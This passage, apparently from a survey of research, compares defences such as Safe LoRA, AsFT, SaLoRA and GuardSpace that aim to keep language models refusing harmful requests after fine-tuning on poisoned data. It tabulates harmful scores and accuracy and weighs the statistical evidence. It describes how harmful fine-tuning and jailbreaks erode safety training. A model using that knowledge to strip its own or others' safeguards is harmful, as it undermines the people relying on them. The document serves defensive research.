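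| Model: Gemma-2-9B | 8.4%, 84.7% | 6.0%, 86.6% |
| Training set: 500 examples | 2.8%, 81.5% | 4.0%, 82.8% |
| Training set: 2,500 examples | 8.8%, 81.6% | 4.0%, 86.0% |
| Harmful examples: AdvBench | 4.0%, 82.3% | 1.6%, 83.7% |
| Harmful examples: BeaverTails | 18.8%, 82.6% | 14.4%, 82.9% |
| Harmful examples: HarmBench | 2.0%, 81.7% | 2.4%, 83.4% |

Averaged over the four models, including the default, Safe LoRA had a harmful score of 12.20% and an accuracy of 84.8%, while AsFT had a harmful score of 7.60% and an accuracy of 87.78%. Averaged over the four tasks, the harmful score was 14.50% for Safe LoRA and 6.90% for AsFT. Most of this 7.6-point gap comes from GSM8K, and without that task the gap is 2.9 points.

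Yang and colleagues report that AsFT's harmful score averages 6.70% across four sources of harmful examples, but the correct average of the four scores is 5.60%. The correction widens AsFT's advantage over Safe LoRA, which averaged 7.60%.

Yang and colleagues compared AsFT with one-shot projection in 18 distinct settings. AsFT had a lower harmful score in 14 of them and higher task accuracy in all 18, although its accuracy advantage was only 0.1 points in one setting and 0.3 in another.

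Zhang and colleagues added GuardSpace to this comparison, again with a poison ratio of 0.10. Their figures for Safe LoRA and AsFT on Llama-2 match Yang and colleagues' exactly, so they probably reused the published results instead of rerunning the methods. If so, the two papers do not provide independent evidence about either method.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
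|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 | 2.4%, 28.9% | 48.0%, 94.5% | 11.2%, 89.2% | 6.0%, 93.3% | 1.2%, 95.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, AG News | 2.4%, 64.7% | 17.6%, 84.3% | 5.6%, 81.2% | 4.0%, 84.3% | 2.4%, 85.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 2.4%, 13.8% | 56.0%, 23.8% | 36.0%, 23.6% | 14.4%, 26.0% | 3.6%, 28.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 4.8%, 49.0% | 30.0%, 66.4% | 10.4%, 50.4% | 7.2%, 63.4% | 3.2%, 65.4% |
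| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 2.0%, 77.2% | 50.0%, 69.8% | 6.0%, 77.0% | 4.8%, 74.2% | 2.8%, 70.2% |

GuardSpace had the lowest harmful score in every row and the highest accuracy of the three defences in every row except Gemma-2. Ordinary fine-tuning made Gemma-2 worse at mathematics, so a method that undid more of the training scored better.

On GSM8K, Safe LoRA can also behave very differently from one model to another. On Llama-2, it kept 98% of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning but removed only 37% of the added harmfulness. On Qwen-2, it kept only 8% of the accuracy gain but removed 78% of the added harmfulness. The large gap between AsFT and Safe LoRA on Llama-2 may therefore be mainly because the projection was too mild there. A stricter threshold would probably have lowered the 36.0% harmfulness score but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

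Zhang and colleagues also report harmful scores for Llama-2 on GSM8K at five poison ratios.

| Poison ratio | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 0.05 | 40.8% | 22.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.10 | 56.0% | 36.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.15 | 34.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.20 | 60.0% | 40.8% | 20.8% | 2.4% |

Average accuracy was similar for all four, from 23.8% for Safe LoRA to 25.9% for GuardSpace. On this task, AsFT beat Safe LoRA at every poison ratio, which is much stronger evidence for AsFT than the AG News average. GuardSpace did better than AsFT when the data contained harmful examples. Its small accuracy advantage may come partly from its larger adapter.

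### Harmless data

Li and colleagues compared SaLoRA with Safe LoRA after one pass over Alpaca. Each cell gives the harmful rates at adapter ranks 16 and 32.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 23.7%, 31.7% | 15.7%, 14.5% | 3.5%, 4.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 15.7%, 13.8% | 10.1%, 9.4% | 2.9%, 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7%, 8.7% | 8.5%, 6.7% | 2.9%, 1.4% |
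| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5%, 71.7% | 63.0%, 66.7% | 31.7%, 36.5% |

SaLoRA was clearly safer in all eight comparisons. It also had a lower harmful rate than Safe LoRA in the adversarial-suffix test.

The main table of task results omits Safe LoRA, so these results do not show which method gives the better trade-off between harmfulness and task performance.

Safe LoRA also did much worse here than in its developers' own tests. At rank 16, it removed only about a third of the harmfulness that fine-tuning on Alpaca had added to Llama-2-7B. Hsu and colleagues had removed nearly all of it with the same model and dataset. Their different prompts and judge may explain part of the discrepancy. Li and colleagues describe Safe LoRA as unstable because it depends on its settings.

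In the tests without poison on AG News and GSM8K, Safe LoRA had exactly the same harmful score and accuracy as the ordinary adapter. Safe LoRA probably left the adapter unchanged because no matrix fell below the similarity threshold. This was not a problem on AG News, where the harmful score was only 2.4%, but on GSM8K the score remained at 8.8%, while AsFT and GuardSpace kept it below 3%.

### Tests by outside researchers

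Entesari and Fazlyab provide the broadest outside comparison. They first trained each chat model on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They ran every method with rank-32 adapters and three random seeds, and left AsFT's penalty weight at its default of 1.

The next table gives the harmful score averaged over SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, and accuracy on GSM8K alone. "Before fine-tuning" refers to the models that have already had the extra safety training.

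| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA | AsFT | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0%, 17.0% | 57.6%, 63.3% | 36.0%, 13.5% | 36.4%, 13.8% | 58.5%, 65.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6%, 25.0% | 67.4%, 30.0% | 51.4%, 25.8% | 53.5%, 23.5% | 69.2%, 25.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6%, 17.5% | 90.6%, 35.5% | 78.7%, 17.3% | 79.9%, 20.5% | 90.5%, 33.3% |

Safe LoRA had a lower harmful score than AsFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, but the average difference was only 1.3 points. AsFT's clearest advantage was on SST-2 with Llama-3.1-8B, where it reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for Safe LoRA.

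On GSM8K, both methods kept harmfulness near its starting level mostly by preventing the model from learning. The ordinary adapter raised Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3%, but accuracy stayed below 14% with either defence. This is consistent with AsFT working mainly by keeping the update small, but a penalty on the wrong directions could also prevent learning.

Entesari and Fazlyab's own method reached 26.7% accuracy on this task with a harmful score of 36.0%. It uses safety examples during training and changes the gradient when a step would make too many of the safe answers less likely. The model could therefore learn somewhat more mathematics at about the same level of harmfulness, although the result varied widely between seeds.

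They also varied the poison ratio on SST-2 with Qwen-3.5-4B. At ratios from 0.05 to 0.5, Safe LoRA's harmful score stayed between 35.1% and 36.4%, and AsFT's between 36.0% and 37.8%. Safe LoRA's score did not rise suddenly as it had in Yang and colleagues' AG News tests, where the rise determined the average.

The extra safety training makes these results harder to interpret because it made two of the models less safe by the researchers' own measure. The harmful score rose from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Even if a defence had perfectly preserved the Llama model's behaviour after this training, the model would still have given harmful responses to more than three quarters of the prompts. The extra training also used a rank-32 adapter. If Entesari and Fazlyab computed V from that stage alone, it had rank 32 at most and was quite unlike the V of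 a vendor's chat model.

SaLoRA's result should be read with even more caution. Entesari and Fazlyab describe the method as computing a safety direction and projecting it out of the gradient at every step, but Li and colleagues' version uses a fixed matrix. If Entesari and Fazlyab's code followed their description, they tested a different method, which Adam could have weakened.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and AlignGuard-LoRA when they introduced CSULoRA. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average IFEval score.

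| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.69%, 73.57% | 2.50%, 76.50% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.58%, 82.96% | 48.85%, 84.42% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12%, 80.89% | 4.04%, 85.06% |
| SaLoRA | 40.58%, 81.59% | 54.62%, 85.00% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 71.54%, 81.77% | 49.23%, 84.39% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73%, 79.20% | 1.35%, 85.78% |

SaLoRA was safer than Safe LoRA on Llama but less safe on Gemma. Safe LoRA restored Gemma's safety almost completely but failed on Llama, where even SaLoRA was still far from safe. AlignGuard-LoRA did not reduce attack success on either model. CSULoRA, which like Safe LoRA edits the adapter after training, did best on both, so these results do not suggest that a constraint must act during training to work well.

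The settings may explain some of this. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used Safe LoRA's default threshold of 0.5 on both models. For SaLoRA, they used 64 safety samples, while Li and colleagues used about 300. They also used the comparison to introduce their own method.

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that *OASIS*, a newer defence that also uses orthogonality, had harmful scores about 60% lower than competitive baselines across four models and the same three tasks. This doesn't settle the question of timing, because OASIS acts before fine-tuning. It perturbs the model during safety training, in directions orthogonal to harmful gradients, and does not constrain the customer's adapter.

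### Orthogonality to reasoning weights

One experiment more directly compares an orthogonality penalty with a projection after training, but it protects reasoning ability instead of refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, started from models trained to solve problems through long written reasoning. These models often complied with harmful requests, and full fine-tuning to teach them to refuse made them worse at reasoning. Training an adapter on refusals avoided most of that loss.

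Xue and Mirzasoleiman then asked whether keeping the safety adapter away from the model's original weights, W, would protect reasoning even better. During training, they added the penalty

β(‖WᵀΔW‖ / (‖W‖‖ΔW‖))²

which measures overlap on the output side. Another version also penalised overlap on the input side. In both, they used a low-rank approximation of W to save memory.

After training, they instead tried removing the part of the update that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of W on each side:

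ΔW_new = s(I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

Here the columns of U and V are the strongest output and input directions of W, so V is not the aligned-minus-base difference. Projection alone made the model less safe because it also removed part of what the adapter had learned about refusing. To compensate, Xue and Mirzasoleiman scaled up the remaining part of the adapter by a factor s, trying several values.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested these variants on a 14-billion-parameter model with a rank-4 adapter. The two-sided projection was the most promising. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, its best version was safer and more accurate than the ordinary adapter. On two programming benchmarks, its trade-off between safety and accuracy was slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. Changing the strength of the training penalty made no significant difference. They call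 the gains from projection "modest yet inconsistent".

This is evidence against assuming that a constraint works better simply because it acts during training. But it is weak evidence about the methods that protect refusals. The projection had an extra setting, s, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted only each method's best trade-offs, so trying different values of s gave the projection more chances to do well. The ordinary adapter also lost little reasoning ability, so there was little to repair.

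Xue and Mirzasoleiman's penalty divides by the size of ΔW, so it depends only on the update's direction. Halving the whole update leaves it unchanged, whereas AsFT's penalty would fall to a quarter. The direction-only penalty had little effect, while AsFT's, which also restrains size, has a large effect. This fits the suspicion that the update's size matters more than its direction, although the two experiments protect different abilities.

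### Thresholds, judges and small samples

Most of these comparisons test each method at only one setting. This is a particular problem for Safe LoRA because its results can depend heavily on its threshold. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests on Mistral, changing the threshold shifted the attack success rate by 27 points, which is larger than almost every gap between Safe LoRA and AsFT. A fairer test would vary Safe LoRA's threshold and AsFT's penalty weight, then compare harmful scores at the same task accuracy.

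Vishnubhotla and colleagues' GSM8K results showed that choosing among trained versions can matter just as much. They studied only Safe LoRA because it edits a finished adapter, which allows a direct before-and-after comparison. Their results therefore do not show how it compares with AsFT or SaLoRA.

Absolute scores from different papers are not comparable, and neither are reductions measured in percentage points. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harmful rate of 1.4% in Li and colleagues' tests and 55.3% in Entesari and Fazlyab's. Li and colleagues used AdvBench and Llama Guard 3. Entesari and Fazlyab used BeaverTails prompts and the BeaverTails classifier, and counted a response as harmful when the classifier gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4.

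The CSULoRA tests and the original Safe LoRA tests both count refusals instead of measuring harm, which is a weakness. Yang and colleagues checked their AsFT results with Llama Guard 3 as a second judge and found close agreement, so the choice of classifier is a smaller concern there.

Small test sets add uncertainty. Nearly all of Yang and colleagues' harmful scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests that they used 250 prompts. If the true harmful rate is q and there are n prompts, the standard error is

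√(q(1 − q)/n)

A rate of 5% measured on 250 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Two methods scoring near 5% would have to differ by about 4 points for chance in the choice of prompts to be an unlikely explanation. In the AG News comparison, only the difference at a poison ratio of 0.20 is that large. At 0.10, AsFT and Safe LoRA differ by four responses.

Li and colleagues tested on at most 156 prompts, so the difference between 8.5% and 2.9% for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 16 is at most about nine responses. The 31-point gap on Mistral is much harder to attribute to chance.

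Results also vary between training runs, and using more prompts does not remove that variation. On GSM8K, the ordinary adapter's harmful score fell from 56% to 34% when the poison ratio rose from 0.10 to 0.15, then rose to 60% at 0.20. More poison should not make a model safer, so a single run's score may be off by about 20 points. Entesari and Fazlyab's repeated runs varied less, with a standard deviation in harmful score of at most 2.6 points for Safe LoRA and AsFT.

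The prompts used to build and test a method can also be similar even when no prompt appears twice. The parts of AdvBench that Li and colleagues used to build and test SaLoRA share a source and a style, which probably favours SaLoRA over Safe LoRA. Entesari and Fazlyab took their safety examples, harmful training examples and test prompts from BeaverTails, which probably favours their method. This is less of a problem for GuardSpace, because its developers used different collections to build the subspace and to test it.

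The results are less informative for developers today because most of the evidence for AsFT and GuardSpace comes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. Before fine-tuning, newer models refuse differently and are much more capable, and AsFT's advantage does not appear in Entesari and Fazlyab's Qwen-3.5 results. However, their poison ratio and extra safety training also differed, so the newer models may not be the reason.

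### Which differences look robust

AsFT's improvement over an ordinary adapter is the best-supported result. AsFT lowered the harmful score in all 18 of Yang and colleagues' settings and in all nine of Entesari and Fazlyab's main comparisons. Its advantage over Safe LoRA is convincing only for poisoned GSM8K data on Llama-2, where it held at every poison ratio. Even there, a stricter threshold for Safe LoRA might have closed much of the gap. The differences on AG News are too small to be a good reason to choose either method.

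GuardSpace has the largest advantage over Safe LoRA. With Llama-2 and GSM8K, its harmful score never exceeded 3.6%, while Safe LoRA's ranged from 8.8% to 40.8%. Prompt choice and ordinary variation between runs are unlikely to explain such a consistent gap. It is still unclear whether other researchers can reproduce it on newer models, with adapters of equal rank and a properly tuned Safe LoRA. The evidence for SafeAnchor's large advantage over Safe LoRA also comes only from its developers' tests.

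SaLoRA's results seem to depend most on the kind of fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-2 and Mistral were much safer with SaLoRA than with Safe LoRA, and the gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the prompts. With poisoned data, SaLoRA helped on one of the five models that outside researchers tested. This agrees with the earlier argument that SaLoRA suits trusted datasets better than data from unknown customers.

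## Whether the aligned-minus-base subspace is specific to safety

Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA all use V, the aligned-minus-base difference, to decide which parts of an update are safe. This makes sense only if safety behaviour occupies a limited set of directions and those directions can be found from V. Ponkshe and colleagues tested both assumptions on five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who developed CSULoRA, acknowledge that V may also capture changes unrelated to safety.

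### What else V contains

V contains changes related to refusals and instruction following, but also to conversation format, such as the markers between turns and when to stop. Subtracting the base checkpoint from the aligned one cannot separate these changes.

Mathematics scores give an idea of how much V contains besides safety. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B scored 5% as a base model and 20% as a chat model, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B went from 21% to 47%. Part of the gain may come from presenting answers in the expected form rather than from better arithmetic, but V contains the weight changes behind it in either case.

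To better isolate safety, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on only the BeaverTails answers labelled safe, then subtracted the base weights. The resulting difference did not include the gain in mathematics, as Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 5.3% to 2.4%. But safety also improved much less. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's average harmfulness fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's chat model scored 1.74. Tests using this difference therefore exclude some of the changes in V that are unrelated to safety, but they measure a much weaker safety effect.

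### Keeping updates inside the strongest directions

Ponkshe and colleagues fully fine-tuned each chat model, with no constraint on the update, separately on 20,000 mathematics examples and on 4,000 harmful examples. They then kept only P_kΔW, the part of each update in the top k output directions of V, and added it back to the chat model. For the mathematics update, they measured accuracy on GSM8K. For the harmful update, they measured average harmfulness on AdvBench, which GPT-4o-mini graded from 1 to 5.

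Projecting an update into any subspace removes part of it, so the experiment needs a comparison with subspaces that carry no information about safety. Ponkshe and colleagues used two controls: Random-K, which picks k of V's singular directions at random instead of taking the strongest, and Random, which takes its directions from a random matrix. If V has full rank, the two controls should behave almost identically, because V's singular directions then span the whole output space and a random selection of them favours no particular part of it.

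They also measured the retained energy, which is the share of an update's squared norm that survives the projection. For a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, this share averages k/d. The retained energy rose linearly with k for all three kinds of subspace, and useful and harmful updates gave the same result. Harmful updates therefore did not lie further outside the strong directions of V than useful ones. If adapters behave the same way, Safe LoRA's similarity test is unlikely to identify the harmful layers.

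The projected models did behave differently. The next table shows the results when k was a quarter of the available directions. Each cell gives accuracy with the useful update, then harmfulness with the harmful update.

| Model | Chat model | Whole update | Top quarter of V | Random-K | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 61%, 2.09 | 53%, 1.80 | 50%, 1.66 | 50%, 1.65 |
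| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 72%, 2.16 | 64%, 1.71 | 63%, 1.55 | 63%, 1.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 2.12 | 74%, 1.56 | 75%, 1.44 | 75%, 1.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13%, 2.80 | 36%, 4.07 | 21%, 3.29 | 16%, 3.11 | 17%, 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20%, 1.74 | 30%, 3.41 | 24%, 2.34 | 23%, 1.91 | 23%, 1.91 |

At the same retained energy, the top directions of V preserved more of the mathematical ability in four of the five models and more of the harmful behaviour in all five. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect on behaviour. This is plausible, since the vendor's training presumably moved the weights furthest where doing so changed behaviour most.

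The inside constraint fares worse here than the word "entangled" suggests, because it keeps exactly the directions in which the harmful update worked best. On Llama-2, the top quarter of V kept 36% of the added harmfulness, compared with 10% for either control, but its mathematics accuracy was only one percentage point higher. A random half of the directions gave Llama-2 an accuracy of 25% and a harmfulness of 2.15, both slightly better than with the top quarter of V.

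Small differences are weak evidence, though, because keeping the top 99% of V's directions should change almost nothing, yet it lowered Llama-2's harmfulness from 3.41 to 3.15. Rounding could be responsible, since the models stored numbers with only about eight significant bits, and adding a projected update back to the weights may lose its smallest entries. The projection does not seem to have broken the models. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point, and the models refused no more than 6% of harmless prompts.

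The safety-only difference gave a similar result for mathematics. With half the directions, Llama-2's useful update reached 5.8% in the strongest directions and about 4.2% in random ones. So even when the difference came from training only on safe answers, its strongest directions helped with mathematics. The harmfulness scores are less informative because the whole harmful update raised them only from 3.54 to 3.84.

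### Removing those directions from a poisoned update

To test an outside constraint built from V, Ponkshe and colleagues trained one update on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed its component in the top k directions of V. If those directions were responsible for the harmful behavior, harmfulness should have fallen faster than accuracy.

Harmfulness and accuracy fell together as k increased. Removing the strongest directions of V reduced accuracy faster than removing random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. Compared with an outside constraint built from random directions, one built from V would therefore reduce accuracy more and make the model no safer. None of the ten single layers tested in Qwen-2.5-1.5B separated safety from mathematics either.

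The table printed with this experiment seems to report the results of keeping the chosen directions, although Ponkshe and colleagues discuss removing them. Its caption is "Parallel projection-based update schemes", their name for keeping the directions, and its scores rise with k towards those of the whole update, as they would if the directions were kept. A second version of the table gives different accuracies for one row of Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The removal results appear only as plotted curves, so the finding that harm and accuracy fall together rests on those curves.

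### Overlap between useful, harmful and alignment updates

V might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also compared updates with each other, without assuming that any of them contained a safety subspace. For each update they took the fewest output directions that account for a chosen share of its squared norm. If the perpendicular unit columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ directions from two updates, the overlap is

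‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂)

This is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other.

Unrelated subspaces also overlap somewhat. The matrix Q₁ᵀQ₂ has k₁k₂ entries, and for random directions in d dimensions each squared entry averages 1/d. The sum is therefore k₁k₂/d, and dividing by the smaller of k₁ and k₂ gives a chance level of

max(k₁, k₂)/d

With 100 and 400 directions in 4,096 dimensions, for example, chance alone gives an overlap of about 0.1.

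Ponkshe and colleagues found that the update from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with the update from training on mathematics than with the alignment update. If a subspace were reserved for safety, the opposite should hold, because alignment adds refusals and harmful fine-tuning removes them, while training on mathematics should mostly avoid that subspace. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the overlap between harmful fine-tuning and alignment was not the largest in any layer of any of the five models.

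One reason might be that the two fine-tuning updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, whereas V came from the vendor's much longer training. This objection applies less to the safety-only comparison because Ponkshe and colleagues trained all three updates themselves. In that comparison, the useful and safety-only updates overlapped most. The safety-only and harmful updates overlapped much less, even though their examples both came from BeaverTails and the shared topics should have pushed them closer together.

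Overlap is still a coarse measure because it depends on how far the weights moved in each direction, not on how that movement affected refusals. Two updates could share nearly all their strong directions but differ in one weak direction that controls whether the model refuses. The experiment is evidence against a large, distinct safety subspace, but it might not detect a very small one.

### The shrinkage hypothesis

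If V does not identify safe directions, the methods built on it, which often make models safer, may work mainly by shrinking the update. Keeping only PΔW or only (I − P)ΔW makes the update smaller. Either would leave the model closer to its original, safer weights, which would explain how opposite rules can both succeed.

The random controls can directly test whether the subspace is specific to safety. Keeping a random half of the directions is the same as removing a random half, so the confusion over the caption does not matter here. The table shows the effect on the update trained on 20% harmful data.

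| Model | Chat model | Whole update | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 60%, 2.16 | 52%, 1.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13%, 2.80 | 37%, 3.60 | 22%, 3.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20%, 1.74 | 30%, 3.08 | 25%, 2.15 |

Using a subspace that contained no information about safety removed between 51% and 81% of the added harmfulness. Testing a defence only against an ordinary adapter could therefore make it look effective even if nothing about it is specific to safety. For instance, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared CSULoRA with other defences but not with a random subspace.

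Other results are consistent with this. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test of Safe LoRA on Llama-3-8B, projection reversed just over half of the rise in attack success and just over half of the fall in refusals of harmless prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues selected the safest version of Safe LoRA for two Llama models on four tasks. In all eight cases, it was less harmful and less accurate than the ordinary adapter, though results for Qwen were mixed.

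However, shrinking the update after training with the random half lost between 50% and 86% of the gain in accuracy, so in some models it removed at least as much of the learning as of the harm. Such shrinking cannot explain cases where a defence removes most of the harm and keeps all of the accuracy, as AsFT appeared to do for Llama-2 on GSM8K. A size penalty during training might do better, but the AsFT experiments did not include one.

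Shrinkage also does not explain every outside constraint. SaLoRA and SafeAnchor block too few directions to shrink a typical update much, so if they protect refusals, they must either block unusually important directions or change training in some other way. Shrinkage is a much more convincing explanation for Safe LoRA and AsFT, which can suppress most of an update.

An update's norm is also a poor guide to its effect. To a first approximation, an update's push towards harmful answers is a weighted sum of its entries, ⟨G, ΔW⟩, where G contains the coefficients. A random projection that keeps a fraction f of the update's squared norm also keeps, on average, a fraction f of this push. Multiplying the whole update by √f gives the same norm as the projection but keeps a fraction √f of the push, which is larger because f is less than 1.

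For example, suppose the update is (1, 1, 1, 1) and its push is the sum of its entries, which is 4. Keeping only the first entry gives (1, 0, 0, 0), with a norm of 1 and a push of 1. Halving every entry gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which also has a norm of 1 but a push of 2.

In Lee and colleagues' test, Safe LoRA restored more refusals than shrinking the adapter to the same norm. This advantage may not come from the direction of V, because a projection onto random directions should also beat uniform shrinking by breaking up the pattern that the adapter learned. Safe LoRA left 8% to 17% of the norm in that test. A random projection that left as much would keep only about 0.6% to 3% of the push, while uniform shrinking would keep 8% to 17%. A random subspace matched for norm would have been a better control than uniform shrinking.

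Ponkshe and colleagues' controls rule out the simplest form of the hypothesis, that only the norm matters. The three subspaces retained the same energy, but the strongest directions of V changed behaviour more. Direction therefore matters, but not in a way that supports an inside constraint. Outside safety research, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) also find in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* that an adapter's starting directions matter most when labelled data are scarce.

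Keeping updates small may also only delay the damage. The early protection that adapters provide weakened with more data, and Guo and colleagues attribute that protection to smaller changes in safety-relevant weights.

### Constraints and features that the tests did not cover

Ponkshe and colleagues projected the updates only after fine-tuning, so their experiments do not show what a model would learn if the constraint applied throughout training. An optimiser might compensate by learning mathematics or harmful behaviour through the permitted directions. The results are therefore strong evidence against treating V as specific to safety, but weaker evidence against every training method that uses V. The experiments also used full fine-tuning, whereas a rank-8 adapter has far fewer directions in which to spread its changes.

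This criticism applies less directly to SaLoRA and GuardSpace because they derive their subspaces from activations on harmful prompts. In a related test, Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations at the last generated token for 5,000 prompts each from mathematics problems, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. Activations for the two harmful sets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics. Replacing the mathematics problems with another set of harmless prompts gave similar results.

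A model can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when their activation subspaces overlap. For example, if the activations are (1, t) on harmful prompts and (−1, t) on harmless ones, where t takes many values, both groups span the same plane, but the sign of the first number separates them perfectly. High overlap is therefore compatible with SaLoRA's probe results, but it strengthens the suspicion that the subspaces in SaLoRA and GuardSpace cover much more than safety.

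Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions in a particular model that strongly affect refusals, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and can be edited without affecting useful abilities. Feature-level evidence also suggests a real but complicated connection between a model's internal representations and its safety behavior. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples were enough to weaken and shift the refusal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and argues that general forgetting cannot fully account for this.

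But preserving such features does not guarantee a safe model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, while comparing two ways of protecting Mistral-7B as it learned three tasks. Training it to match the original model's output scores kept the refusal direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976, but attack success was still 46.7%. Training on written refusals changed the direction much more, to a similarity of 0.718, and lowered attack success to 1.0%. The original model complied with 52.1% of the harmful prompts, so keeping its features left much of its unsafe behavior in place.

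The strongest evidence that safety and task learning can be separated comes from a study that did not use V. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K data mixed with 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 93.6%. They then trained it for ten epochs on a single refusal example, which an algorithm had selected from 256 candidates. The attack success rate fell to 0%, and math accuracy stayed at 84.7%. On Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the same procedure brought the attack success rate slightly below its original level and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

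A correction can evidently remove harm from these models and leave their mathematical ability intact. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient on refusal examples has few important directions, and that these are nearly opposite to the gradient on harmful examples. This supports the premise that safety can depend on few directions, at least around a given set of weights. It doesn't support using V to find them, because their method never computes V. The method also adds a new update instead of projecting an old one, so it does not show that deleting those directions during fine-tuning would work equally well.

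### Orthogonality to the model's main directions

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, seem to contradict Ponkshe and colleagues more directly. They trained chat models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, harmful requests written to get around a model's safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training an adapter lowered the success rate of one set of unseen jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.45%, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell only from 45.8% to 45.6%. Full fine-tuning on the same data made the model equally safe but reduced its mathematics accuracy to 32.6%.

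To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the safety update ΔW with the original weights W. They took the eight strongest input directions of each and computed the cosine similarity between every pair. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that an adapter places safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model uses for its existing abilities. For reasoning models, Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that full fine-tuning changes the weights in many unnecessary directions and disturbs those needed for reasoning.

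But Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the strongest directions of W, whereas these defences depend on how a safety update relates to the updates that later fine-tuning will produce. Suppose W mainly uses the first of three input directions, while the safety update and a later task update both use the second. Both updates are then orthogonal to W's main direction but overlap completely with each other. The findings of Mou and colleagues and of Ponkshe and colleagues can therefore both be true.

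Unrelated directions would also have low similarity. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. The largest of the 64 values in an eight-by-eight comparison would be about 0.04. Mou and colleagues report the few matrices with the largest values, where it would be higher still. Much of the orthogonality could also come from the adapter's input factor, which partly keeps its random starting values. Initialisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adapters trained on finance and programming were more similar to W and did more damage to general abilities. Those adapters may have moved further from their starting values.

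Mou and colleagues give a useful reason not to judge updates by size alone. In most layers, the adapter's update was larger than the one from full fine-tuning, yet it changed the model's internal activations less on harmless prompts and did less damage to general abilities. The shrinkage hypothesis therefore needs to refer to how much an update changes the model's behaviour as well as the update's Frobenius norm.

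The comparison may even count against V being specific to safety. Mou and colleagues' nearly orthogonal updates came from small adapters that learned only refusals on top of a finished chat model. V comes from a vendor's far broader training, which usually changes all the weights. It should therefore be more like the updates from their full fine-tuning, which overlapped substantially with the directions the model already relied on.

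## Whether orthogonality lasts through training

A subspace that fits the aligned model may not fit the model that fine-tuning produces. SaLoRA, GuardSpace and AsFT each compute their directions once, before training starts. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar hard constraint. The method computes a projector from the aligned model's activations on harmful prompts and multiplies every later update by it on the input side. The paper presents this as enough to preserve the original alignment throughout fine-tuning.

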